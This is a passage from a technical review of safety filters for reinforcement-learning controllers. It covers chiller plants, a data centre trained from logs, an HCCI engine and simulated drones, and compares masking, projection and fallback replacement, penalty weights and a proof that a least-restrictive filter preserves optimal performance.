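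For a reading with an upper limit $u$, let $\mu(s,a)$ be the average of the ten forecasts and $\sigma(s,a)$ their standard deviation. The filter allows action $a$ only if

$$\mu(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma(s,a) \le u$$

and the matching condition holds for every other limit. Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

Suppose the supply water may not exceed 7.2 °C. If the forecasts for one action average 6.9 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the average plus the standard deviation is 7.1 °C, and the filter allows the action. If the forecasts for another average 6.7 °C with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, the sum is 7.4 °C, and the filter rejects the action even though its average forecast is cooler.

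The Gaussian process in RL-CBF served the same purpose, but the margin here is smaller than the two standard deviations in the earlier example. If forecast errors were Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, an action that barely passed the filter would still break the limit about 16% of the time. The standard deviation measures only how much the networks' forecasts differ. If all ten networks make the same error, $\sigma$ is small and the filter can pass an unsafe action.

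In each control period, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It generates up to 100,000 candidate actions that respect the limits on settings.
2. The networks forecast the result of each candidate, and the filter removes those that fail the test.
3. In 95% of periods, the agent picks the candidate with the lowest $\mu_E + \sigma_E$, where $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the average and standard deviation of the energy forecasts.
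4. In the other 5%, it explores by picking at random, with a preference for a low $\mu_E - \sigma_E$.

Uncertainty about energy use counts against an action in normal operation and in its favour during exploration. If one action is forecast to use 300 ± 5 kilowatts and another 305 ± 20, the agent normally compares the upper ends of the forecasts and picks the first, because 305 is less than 325. When it explores, it compares the lower ends and is more likely to pick the second, because 285 is less than 295. Uncertainty about a limit always counts against an action, so even exploratory actions have to pass the filter. With 288 control periods a day, the agent explores about 14 times daily.

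### When no action qualifies

The agent handed control back to the Sequence of Operations if the filter removed every candidate action, if the agent had broken a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if a software fault left it without an action. Staff at either company could also switch the agent off if its choices worried them, and Trane then had to switch it on again by hand. The building's own management system ran further safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

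Sometimes the list of candidate actions was empty because the limits contradicted each other, not because the plant was in danger. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. One limit on a water temperature depended on six other quantities, some measured and others chosen by the manager. In several cases, Luo and colleagues found that the existing controller was taking actions that the agent's limits ruled out, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits.

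To limit wear, a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before switching one off, the controller has to check that the others can meet the cooling demand for that long. The networks forecast only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore set the number of running chillers with a rule based on engineering knowledge and past data, instead of using the learned part of the agent.

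### Networks that ignored the action

The filter did not include an energy balance. Luo and colleagues consider a detailed physical model of each building too costly to develop and maintain. They still needed knowledge of the plant, because their first networks had learned to ignore the agent's actions.

The problem came from the old controller's records. The controller followed fixed rules and hardly changed many of its settings, so a network could forecast well from the state alone. A filter is useless if its network does this, because every candidate gets the same forecast and the filter either passes or rejects them all. The average forecast error on the old records did not reveal the problem.

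Luo and colleagues therefore collected a few dozen relationships that they expected from engineering knowledge and confirmed in the data. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a cooling load of about 700 kilowatts, but less at about 2,800 kilowatts. In each test, they changed one setting in a recorded state and compared the resulting change in the network's forecast with the expected change. The average result over all tests became their main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

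Limiting each forecast's inputs to the settings and measurements likely to affect it improved the networks, as did training only on data from the agent's own operation. The old controller had produced about ten times as much data, but with too little variation to separate the effect of one setting from another. The agent's exploration made up for such gaps in the real buildings, as the energy balance did in the simulated data hall.

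### Savings and constraint results

To compare the two controllers fairly, Luo and colleagues alternated them daily. They discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The agent reduced energy use by about 9% at the university and 13% in the mixed-use building.

Trane had tuned the Sequence of Operations before the trials, so the saving against an average plant might be larger. But the trials took place while the weather was changing between warm and cool, and the agent saved most in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days the equipment runs near full capacity, so there is less to optimise. The saving over a full year could therefore be different.

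The evidence on safety is less precise. For one of the trials, Luo and colleagues chart how often each limit on a sensor reading was met. The agent stayed within the limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The results don't include the total number of violations or their size.

The agent seems to have been about as safe as the controller it replaced, but nobody knows how much of that was due to the uncertainty margin. Luo and colleagues did not run the agent with a different $\alpha$ or without the filter. Each version would have needed its own long trial, because the weather, the equipment and the sensors kept changing.

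In some periods, a sensor inside a chiller read 1.1 °C higher than the main supply sensor, to which the 7.2 °C limit applied. The agent learned that it could set the chiller to 8.3 °C and still get a reading of 7.2 °C at the main sensor. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction, and it saved energy. But the agent would have adapted to a faulty main sensor in the same way. The filter constrains the measured temperature, so it keeps the building safe only if the measurement is right.

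### Learning from a data centre's logs

The agent in the commercial buildings had to explore to learn what its settings did, which the operator of a production data centre may not allow. Zhan and colleagues trained their agent entirely on logs and then let it control two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China. The servers in these rooms run a video-sharing website.

Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units that blow air over pipes of chilled water. The agent sets the fan speed and the opening of the water valve for each unit. Its training data came from 20 months of operation in one room (about 180,000 records) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000), recorded at five-minute intervals. Conventional PID controllers had produced nearly all of the recorded actions, so the data covers a narrow range of them.

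Learning from logs removes the danger of exploration but creates another problem. As with DDPG, training estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, and for an action missing from the logs the estimate may be far too high. An exploring agent would try the action and correct the estimate, but an agent that learns offline cannot. Zhan and colleagues therefore train the policy $\pi$ to maximise the average over the records of

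$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) \;-\; \lVert \pi(s) - a\rVert^2 \;-\; \ell_{\text{sym}}(s,\pi(s)) .$$

The second term keeps the policy close to the recorded action $a$. The last term comes from time-reversal symmetry.

### Running the model backwards

The basic laws of mechanics have the same form when time runs backwards. Zhan and colleagues use this idea to check their transition model. One network compresses the state into a shorter list of numbers, $z$, and does the same for the action. A second network, $f$, predicts how much $z$ will change in the next period. A third, $g$, starts from the later state and predicts the change when time runs backwards. The two changes should cancel, so training penalises

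$$\ell_{\text{sym}} = \lVert f(z,a) + g(z + f(z,a),\,a)\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that $z$ is the room temperature. At 24.0 °C, $f$ predicts a rise of 0.5 degrees, so the next temperature is 24.5 °C. From there, $g$ should predict a change of −0.5 degrees. If it predicts −0.3 instead, the result is 24.2 °C, which is 0.2 degrees above the starting temperature, and the penalty is 0.04.

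The penalty is compatible with the second law of thermodynamics, even though heat flowing from hot to cold does not look the same in reverse. It requires only that a forward step and the matching backward step agree, not full physical symmetry. Because $g$ is a separate network, it can learn a reverse process that never happens in nature, so cooling can satisfy the condition as well as a frictionless pendulum can.

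The condition is weak for the same reason. A model in which more cold air warms the room could satisfy it perfectly, so it guarantees neither conservation of energy nor the right direction of heat flow. In practice, it is probably useful as a warning that an action is unfamiliar. Training makes $f$ and $g$ agree on the recorded data, but they are more likely to disagree about unfamiliar actions, and the last term in the policy's objective steers the agent away from those actions. The disagreement between the ten networks in the commercial buildings gave a similar warning.

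The model is a graph neural network that also encodes the room's layout by linking each sensor to nearby sensors and to the cooling units that affect it. In tests on historical data from one room, both the graph and the symmetry penalty reduced the forecast error.

### Limits in the reward and 2,000 hours of operation

The temperature limit, 25 °C in the cold aisles, follows standard practice in the industry. Engineers at the site also suggested a limit on the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit. Both enter through reward shaping. For each cold-aisle sensor with temperature $T$, the reward falls in proportion to

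$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,T-25}\big),$$

which is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. The penalty therefore starts to grow before the air reaches the limit. The other penalty for air temperature has the same form. Fan speed cubed and valve opening also reduce the reward.

Zhan and colleagues inspected what the policies proposed before connecting them to the plant, and the operator increased the agent's authority in stages. The agent first controlled four units in a room while PID controllers ran the rest, then six units, and finally all of them. The researchers describe no filter that checks each action against a forecast during operation.

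The deployed system also averages the policy's last five outputs to protect the equipment from abrupt changes, but this delays the response to an emergency. If the policy's output suddenly jumps to full cooling, the units receive that setting only 20 minutes later.

Between January and December 2024, the agent operated for more than 2,000 hours in total without violating the temperature or operating limits. In the longest comparison, it controlled four units in one room for 14 days, followed by 14 days of PID control. The results show that an agent trained on logs can run a production room for weeks without overheating it, but not that the agent was safer than PID, which also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C during its two weeks.

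The cooling units reportedly used 14 to 21% less energy for each unit of energy the servers used. This saving covers only the air side of the cooling system. In the first room, the cooling units used about 25 kilowatts and the servers about 550, so even a 21% saving is about 5 kilowatts, or about 1% of server power.

The agent saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly wider, which could have moved some of the work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water when the agent took over, but they do not report the chillers' power. The highest savings, 20 and 21%, also come from comparing autumn runs with PID control in May, although the server loads were similar.

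### A stricter limit on a test rig

The operator would not tolerate a violation in the production rooms, so Zhan and colleagues built a small room with 22 servers and one cooling unit to compare the methods. They lowered the limit to 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads.

Some of the other learning methods saved energy by letting the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit. Zhan and colleagues' agent stayed within the limit at every load. It also did so when they made the temperature penalty five or ten times as strong, and its energy use changed little. This suggests that the result did not depend on one particular penalty weight, although each run lasted only six hours.

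Removing the symmetry penalty made the agent save less energy on the rig. Zhan and colleagues do not report whether removing it also led to more violations, so the penalty's effect on safety is unknown.

### An engine with unmapped limits

Offline learning needs months of records from a plant that already runs safely. A new type of engine may have no such records, and engineers may not know which settings are dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained an agent under these conditions on a half-litre, single-cylinder research engine.

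The engine uses homogeneous charge compression ignition (HCCI), in which the mixture of fuel and air ignites when the piston compresses it, without the spark used in an ordinary petrol engine. Hot exhaust gas that the valves trap from the previous cycle helps the mixture ignite. The engine is efficient and produces little soot or nitrogen oxide, but the combustion is hard to control. A rapid rise in pressure can damage the engine. If the mixture is too cool, it may not burn properly, and the trapped gas then affects the next cycle.

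At 1,500 revolutions per minute, a combustion cycle lasts 80 milliseconds. For every cycle, the agent sets the valve timing and the injection times for petrol and ethanol. Its main goal is to deliver a requested load, which Bedei and colleagues measure as an average pressure on the piston. According to them, earlier agents on real engines adjusted a single setting within a narrow range or chose from a list of fixed settings. One of those agents used the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues designed.

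Bedei and colleagues allow pressure to rise by at most 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation. They also treat a cycle as out of bounds if its load is more than 0.3 bar below the requested load, because it may have misfired. Engineers chose these limits, but nobody knew in advance which settings would violate them.

The control unit uses the first law of thermodynamics to calculate, from the measured cylinder pressure, how much heat the fuel released and at what crank angle half the fuel had burned. These values help describe the state. But no available model of homogeneous charge compression ignition (HCCI) was accurate enough to predict the next cycle, so the safety filter had to rely on measurements.

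### Mapping the permitted region

Before the agent starts, a measurement program explores the engine. It begins with settings known to be safe and moves away in small steps along fixed directions, such as a longer injection with the same valve timing. It turns back after a violation. Because the previous cycle affects what is safe, the program sorts cycles into classes by how the last combustion went and keeps a separate map for each class.

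Chance plays a large part in HCCI, so one bad cycle does not fix a limit for good. Let $R_{\text{lim}}$ be the current limit along one direction, measured as a distance from the starting point, and $z$ the number of times the program has updated it. A safe cycle beyond the limit or a violation inside it, at distance $R$, changes the limit to

$$R_{\text{lim}}^{\text{new}} = \frac{z\,R_{\text{lim}} + R}{z+1} .$$

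If the limit is 0.50 after four updates and a cycle at 0.60 proves safe, the limit rises to 0.52. A violation at 0.45 then lowers it to about 0.51. New results move the limit less as evidence accumulates.

This method has to violate the limits to find them. The measurements took 68,000 cycles, or about an hour and a half of running time, and Bedei and colleagues do not count the violations during this stage. Their results for the agent therefore start after the riskiest part of the exploration, as did the results for Dalal and colleagues' safety layer.

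Garg and colleagues expand the permitted range while the agent learns. Their heat-pump agent started at a safe 15 degrees of subcooling, then tried 12 and 18. The pressure stayed safe at 18, so the agent treated everything from 3 to 18 degrees as permitted. In a test with a higher pressure limit, it also tried 18.7 degrees. Bedei and colleagues map the engine's limits first because the engine has three settings to explore, compared with the heat pump's one, and their limits change from cycle to cycle.

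### Checking an action against its neighbours

The agent rarely proposes settings that lie exactly along one of the measured directions. The filter estimates the limit from the nearest ones, a method called k-nearest neighbours. It gives more weight $w_l$ to a direction that is closer to the proposal and to one whose limit rests on more updates. The largest permitted distance from the starting point is

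$$R_{\text{safe}} = 0.15 + \sum_l w_l\,R_{\text{lim},l} .$$

If the proposed action is beyond this distance, the filter moves it straight back towards the starting point until it is within the limit. Unlike a projection, this generally doesn't give the nearest safe action, but it is quick to calculate.

Suppose two neighbouring directions have limits of 0.5 and 0.7 and equal weights. Their average is 0.6, so $R_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.75. With two settings, a proposal of (0.8, 0.6) has length 1, and the filter shortens it to (0.6, 0.45).

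Bedei and colleagues chose the tolerance of 0.15 by experience. It widens the permitted region, whereas the margin used in the commercial buildings narrows it. They accept small violations so that the agent can learn where the limits are, and they argue that the measured limits were already cautious. This suits an engine that can survive a slightly rough cycle, but the same tolerance could be disastrous in a reactor near thermal runaway.

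### Results on the test bench

After 2,000 cycles, the filter was replacing 88.5% of the agent's actions in one typical class of cycles. The agent received a penalty for each replacement, and the share replaced fell to 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. The reward levelled off after about 50,000 cycles, which took 1.1 hours of engine time, or around two hours with pauses for training and occasional faults.

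Bedei and colleagues describe the pressure violations in the first 1,000 cycles as minor and attribute them to random variation and the tolerance. Violations were much rarer in the last 1,000 cycles. The researchers do not report how many violations occurred over the whole training run.

They then compared the trained agent with a neural-network controller from earlier work, which they had fitted to the same 68,000 cycles of measurements.

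| | Learning agent | Neural-network controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles over the pressure limit | 19 | 330 |
| Average excess (bar per degree) | 0.61 | 1.18 |
| Typical error in load (bar) | 0.137 | 0.107 |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

The large difference in violations is partly due to the controller chosen for comparison. The neural-network controller cannot take the pressure limit into account, while the agent's reward penalised exceeding it. At high loads, the agent learned to delay combustion, which kept the pressure from rising too fast.

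In a second experiment, the agent had to raise the share of energy from ethanol to 50%. Its initial policy never exceeded 25%. The new settings lay outside the measured region, so Bedei and colleagues switched the filter off. They reduced the random variation in the agent's actions and let the policy change slowly over 120,000 cycles.

In test runs, the number of pressure violations fell from 159 at the start to 64 halfway through and 4 at the end. The agent came close to the ethanol target, but its typical load error rose from 0.139 to 0.237 bar. Bedei and colleagues do not explain why there were 159 violations at the start, when the agent's starting policy had produced only 19 in the earlier comparison. Ethanol may also have helped reduce the violations, because it resists self-ignition more than petrol does.

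The penalty for fast pressure rises did not increase during this training, so the agent seems to have explored without serious trouble. But one successful run does not show that slow changes are safe in general. The filter could not have stopped a dangerous action, and the agent had no forecast for detecting one in advance.

Bedei and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is its long measurement stage. They would like the filter to learn its limits while the agent trains, but expect this to be difficult because every change to the filter also changes the environment the agent is learning to control.

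## What filtering actions does to learning and final performance

None of the trials on cooling plants and engines compared the same agent with and without its filter on the same task, so they do not show how much the filter reduced performance. In the simulated data hall, Safari's protection increased power use by about 3.4%, but that figure does not show how much each cause contributed. Most evidence on the causes comes from simulated drones and robots, where researchers can repeat training many times and change one thing at a time.

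### Safe actions that the filter rejects

Suppose the servers in a hall give off 100 kilowatts of heat, the supply air is at 20 °C, and the agent chooses only the airflow. The fans use 10 kilowatts at 10 kilograms of air per second, and their power grows with the cube of the flow.

| Airflow | Settled temperature | Fan power |
|---|---|---|
| 7 kg/s | 34.2 °C | 3.4 kW |
| 8 kg/s | 32.4 °C | 5.1 kW |
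| 9 kg/s | 31.1 °C | 7.3 kW |
| 10 kg/s | 30.0 °C | 10.0 kW |

The 32 °C limit rules out 7 and 8 kilograms per second, so any safe controller needs at least 7.3 kilowatts of fan power here. A filter with a one-degree margin also rejects 9 kilograms per second, so the margin adds 2.7 kilowatts and raises fan power to 10 kilowatts.

Caution can also come from a crude description of the safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues propose a form of action masking for continuous settings that squeezes the agent's whole range into a safe range. If the full range is $[a_{\min}, a_{\max}]$ and the safe one is $[b_{\min}, b_{\max}]$, an output $a$ becomes

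$$\tilde a = b_{\min} + (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{b_{\max}-b_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}} .$$

The safe range must have the same centre as the full range. If the fans can deliver 5 to 15 kilograms per second and every flow above 8.3 is safe, the widest safe range centred on 10 runs from 8.3 to 11.7. If the agent outputs 7, it becomes 9.0, which is safe. But the agent can no longer choose flows between 11.7 and 15, although they are also safe.

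### Credit for an action the agent did not take

After each control period, the agent stores a record of the state, an action, the reward and the next state. When the filter has changed the action, the designer must decide whether to record the action the agent proposed or the one the filter substituted.

Suppose the reward in the same hall is the negative of fan power. The agent has tried airflows of 9 and 10 kilograms per second and observed the fan power at each. It has never observed the result of 7, but it estimates from the trend that the fans would use 3.4 kilowatts. It therefore proposes 7. The filter rejects this, a fallback controller applies 10, and the fans use 10 kilowatts.

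If the agent stores the executed action, it correctly records that running the fans at 10 kilograms per second uses 10 kilowatts. But its estimate for 7 stays at 3.4 kilowatts, so it proposes 7 again in the next period, and the fans keep running at 10. If it stores the proposed action, the record is physically wrong, because 7 kilograms per second does not use 10 kilowatts. This record is still more useful, because it correctly gives the result of proposing 7 while the filter is running. The agent switches to 9 and saves 2.7 kilowatts.

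| Filter's response to 7 kg/s | Stored record | New estimate for 7 kg/s | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback applies 10 kg/s | Executed action | 3.4 kW (unchanged) | 7 kg/s |
| Fallback applies 10 kg/s | Proposed action | 10.0 kW | 9 kg/s |
| Projection applies 9 kg/s | Proposed action | 7.3 kW | 7 or 9 kg/s |
| Projection applies 9 kg/s | Proposed action, with a 1 kW penalty | 8.3 kW | 9 kg/s |

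When projection replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, proposing either action has the same result, so the agent has no reason to learn to propose the safe action itself. A small penalty for each correction gives the agent a higher return for proposing the safe action.

Which action to record also depends on the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms such as DDPG and TD3 can learn from actions that another controller chose, but on-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that the current policy generated the data. Actions that come from the filter violate this assumption.

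### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues measured these effects on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone at a fixed point in a vertical plane. The drone task has six state variables, two settings and small random disturbances. All the filters for a task used the same control invariant set, so they classified the same actions as safe and differed only in how they handled unsafe ones. The researchers trained five learning algorithms, with ten runs of each combination.

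No filtered agent violated the limits at any point. Unfiltered agents violated them during training, some even after their performance had levelled off.

The table shows results for the trained drone agents that stored their proposed actions. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. "Corrected" is the share of steps in which the filter changed the action. "Continuous" and "discrete" describe the settings the agent can choose, and DQN is an algorithm for discrete choices.

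| Algorithm | Replacement by a random safe action | Projection | Masking | Corrected, replacement | Corrected, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 | 23% | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 | 2% | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 12% | 26% |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 | 0% | 12% |

Replacement scored best on average. Projection scored best only with continuous PPO, and masking only with TD3. With SAC, the fifth algorithm, replacement again beat projection (−0.15 against −0.20), and the filter corrected 5% of actions under replacement, compared with 52% under projection. The scores for discrete PPO varied by about 0.15 between episodes and runs, which makes its ranking less certain.

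The filter's effect on performance also varied. Discrete PPO without a filter scored −0.11 and was safe in the final tests, so replacement barely lowered its score, but projection lowered it a lot. Continuous PPO without a filter scored −0.86 and was in the unsafe region 94% of the time, and every filter improved its score.

The tie in the fan example probably explains part of projection's high correction rate. A random replacement is usually worse than a well-chosen safe action, so the agent has a reason to avoid triggering it. Krasowski and colleagues also point out that projection puts the plant at the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions are safe in the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost no safe actions. They add that small numerical errors can make the optimisation problem unsolvable, and the filter then needs a backup.

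On the pendulum, most combinations scored between −0.06 and −0.15, so the task hardly distinguishes the filters. It does show that the stored action matters. Continuous PPO with projection scored −0.06 when it stored proposed actions. When it stored executed ones, it scored −1.14, and the filter was still correcting 76% of actions after training. On the drone, discrete PPO with random replacement fell from −0.13 to −0.42 with the same change. TD3, an off-policy algorithm, scored about the same either way (−0.19 and −0.18).

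Storing the proposed action with a constant penalty for each correction worked best on average and beat the unfiltered agents' average score. With discrete PPO and projection, the penalty cut the correction rate from 46% to 2% and improved the score from −0.34 to −0.24.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement by a fallback controller with such a penalty because it is simple and performed well. They would use projection mainly where engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller. However, their two small balancing tasks are weak support for a general rule. On the simulated energy site of Ceusters and colleagues, projection's final performance was slightly better than the fallback rule's.

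### Training with the filter switched on

An engineer could also train an agent without a filter in simulation and add one only when the agent takes over the plant. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared this with three changes to the training:

- The filter corrects the agent's actions during training as well.
- The reward falls by $\alpha\lVert a - a^*\rVert^2$, where $a$ is the proposed action, $a^*$ the corrected one and $\alpha$ a weight. A large correction therefore costs more than a small one.
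- Each episode starts from a state that the filter can keep safe. The program draws a random state, asks the filter for a safe plan and draws again if there is none.

The task was to fly a simulated drone around a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking a limit. A predictive safety filter planned 20 steps ahead, 50 times a second. The agent learned with PPO and earned up to 1 point per step, for a maximum of 250.

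The experiment also measured chattering, the rapid switching that occurs when an agent keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps pushing back. On a cooling plant, this would wear out valves and compressors. Chattering is calculated by dividing $\lVert \Delta u\rVert$, the overall size of the change in settings from one step to the next, by the length of a step.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Chattering, with filter | Training steps in violation |
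|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter reduced the return of the agent in the first row by about 10%. Part of this loss came from the limits themselves, because without the filter the agent could cut through forbidden space. The rest came from using a policy that had been trained without the filter. Training with all three changes recovered well over half of the loss.

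Plain reward shaping recovered nearly as much: the gap between 210.3 and 214.1 is small compared with the spread of about 14 points across starting states and training runs. The filter's clear advantage was in training, where it cut violations from two thirds of all steps to about one in 450. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened the limits so that the filter would always find a solution. There were no violations in the final tests with the filter.

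They also trained agents with every combination of the three changes. Filtering brought training violations close to zero, especially when combined with safe starting states. Safe starts also made learning much faster, because the agent no longer spent episodes in situations it could not recover from. The penalty reduced chattering and raised the return. Agents with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than the plain agent, and they passed a return of 200 with 2.5 times fewer steps.

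The researchers then flew policies trained in simulation on a real drone, five times each. Out of a possible 375 points, the plain agent scored 263.5 and the agent with all three changes and $\alpha = 1$ scored 316.1. An agent trained with a penalty of 1 per violation and no filter scored 311.7 and chattered less. The flights confirm that a policy should learn about the limits before it is used with the filter, but are only weak evidence that it must learn them from the filter.

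### How strong the penalty should be

In the drone task, the return changed by only about 6% as $\alpha$ went from 0.1 to 100. A fixed penalty can be much harder to set. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a simulated robot to reach the right button among moving obstacles, and subtracted a constant from the reward whenever the filter triggered an emergency stop. A penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of stops. At 0.1, the agent avoided stops above all else and performed far worse at its task.

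They tried correcting actions before the robot starts them. Their emergency filter checks the robot many times during each action and stops it if the next moment might be unsafe. The added check looks at the whole action in advance. If the action might lead to a stop, the program either draws random alternatives until one passes or looks for a safe target point along the intended path.

For a simulated robot arm working next to a person, random replacement and projection each cut emergency stops from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce the reward, and projection reduced it slightly. Projection worked better in the tasks with mobile robots, because the random search often found no safe alternative. These figures exclude the gentler corrections that replaced the emergency stops. The replacement can still be worthwhile for equipment that is harmed by abrupt changes.

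### Dependence on the filter

The drone table shows how much an agent can come to rely on a filter. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent had the highest return of all while the filter was running. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off, the agent's return fell from 214.1 to 31.2, because it had learned to fly with the filter keeping the drone within its limits.

With $\alpha = 10$, the average return was the same with and without the filter, so a stronger penalty removed the loss of performance. Every agent still violated the limits when tested without the filter, although those with larger penalties did so less often.

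This matters on a plant whenever the filter might be unavailable, for example after a sensor fault. If an operator switches off a faulty filter and leaves the agent running, the agent may control the plant worse than one trained without protection. Handing control to the fallback controller is safer.

### Computing time

In the simulated drone task, the predictive filter with $\alpha = 1$ raised the time per training step from 2.3 to 11.6 milliseconds. At that rate, an agent that needs 2.5 times fewer steps still needs about twice the computing time. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a slower, more detailed simulator, the time per step rose only from 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds. On a real plant, where a step takes minutes, the number of steps matters far more than the computing time.

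The amount of computation also depends on how many actions the filter has to check. With a fallback controller, the filter checks only the proposed action. With masking, it has to check every action the agent could choose, which would mean a trillion combinations for an agent with 12 settings of 10 values each. If a projection is a quadratic programme, its computing time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, which is usually manageable.

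A 15-minute control period leaves ample time for most of these calculations. Computation time becomes a constraint in an engine with an 80-millisecond cycle, or in a filter that must plan many steps ahead for a large plant.

### When a filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that, under ideal conditions, an agent with a filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that never enters the unsafe region. This comparison excludes policies that earn more by entering that region.

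Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest control invariant set within the limits. An action is safe in state $s$ if it is certain to keep the next state in $\Omega^*$, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of all such actions. A perfect filter $\varphi$ turns each proposal $a$ into an action $\varphi(s,a)$ and has two properties:

- $\varphi(s,a)$ is always in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.
- If $a$ is already in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, then $\varphi(s,a) = a$.

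The second property makes the filter least restrictive, since the filter never changes a safe action. The theorem also requires that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, rewards are bounded, and neither the plant's behaviour nor the filter changes over time.

The theorem has three parts. The plant stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout learning, whatever actions the agent proposes. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. If the learned policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered problem, then the value of the policy and filter together is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's value.

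The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. From the agent's side, every action is available, but some have unusual effects. The best achievable value $V(s)$ then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\varphi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $\varphi(s,a)$. As $a$ runs through all possible proposals, $\varphi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe actions: the first property keeps unsafe actions out, and the second ensures that no safe action is missing. The maximum is therefore the same as

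$$V(s) = \max_{a\,\in\,A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

which is the equation for the best safe policy. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best values are equal. The rest of the proof observes that a policy earns the same reward whether the filter counts as part of the environment or as part of the controller.

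In the fan example, a perfect filter might turn proposals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 kilograms per second into 9, 9, 9 and 10. The lowest fan power over all four proposals is then 7.3 kilowatts, the same as over the two safe flows. If a cautious filter turns all four into 10, the second property fails and learning cannot reduce fan power below 10 kilowatts.

The proof assumes that the agent learns from its proposed actions and the rewards that follow them. It does not cover storing the executed actions instead, which badly harmed PPO. It also describes only the eventual result, so it is consistent with the poor scores of some filtered drone agents after 200,000 training steps.

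### Why perfect filters are rare

Engineers can rarely compute the largest control invariant set. According to the paper on the theorem, dynamic programming, which works backwards through a grid of states, is practical for up to about six continuous state variables, and a server hall with dozens of sensors has far more. Faster methods usually find a smaller set, and a filter based on that set rejects some safe actions.

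Uncertainty is a second obstacle. The theorem requires a zero probability of failure, so the filter must account for every possible outcome of an action. If its bounds on the server load are wider than the real variation, it rejects safe actions.

The theorem also does not cover a filter that improves with data while the filter is changing, because the agent's environment changes with it. The temporary drops in reward after some updates to the adaptive shield may be an example.

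The theorem is still useful in practice. An engineer who wants more performance from a safe agent should look first at the actions that the filter rejects unnecessarily. A better model, tighter bounds on disturbances or a larger invariant set can reduce these rejections.

### Learning the filter

The paper on the theorem approximates a perfect filter by learning one, which requires no equations for the plant. The test used a simulated car with 40 or 72 sensor readings, which had to drive to a goal between pillars or circle at high speed inside a square wall. Before training on either task began, a separate agent learned a fallback policy solely for staying away from obstacles, along with a network that estimates how safe each state is.

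One version of the filter uses this network's safety estimate and switches to the fallback policy if the estimate is too low. The other version simulates the agent's proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car comes safely to a stop. A stationary car stays safe, so a stop can serve as the end of the plan, much like the terminal set of a predictive safety filter.

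The agent filtered with the network alone committed fewer violations than either of two unfiltered methods, but it still committed some. The agent with the simulated plan committed none in five runs of each task. Both filtered agents finished with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the circling task, the agent with the simulated plan learned faster and got more reward, probably because it spent less time hitting the wall.

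The violation counts exclude the filter's training, which took 2 million steps in the simulator, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 steps for the tasks. The planning filter also used the simulator to make forecasts, so it had no model error. A cooling plant would need a good simulator for both training and forecasting.

### Choosing a safe action by its expected reward

Fallback and random replacement actions are chosen without regard to how well the plant will perform afterwards. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose among the safe actions by predicted reward. Their method is for problems with finitely many states, where the agent keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$.

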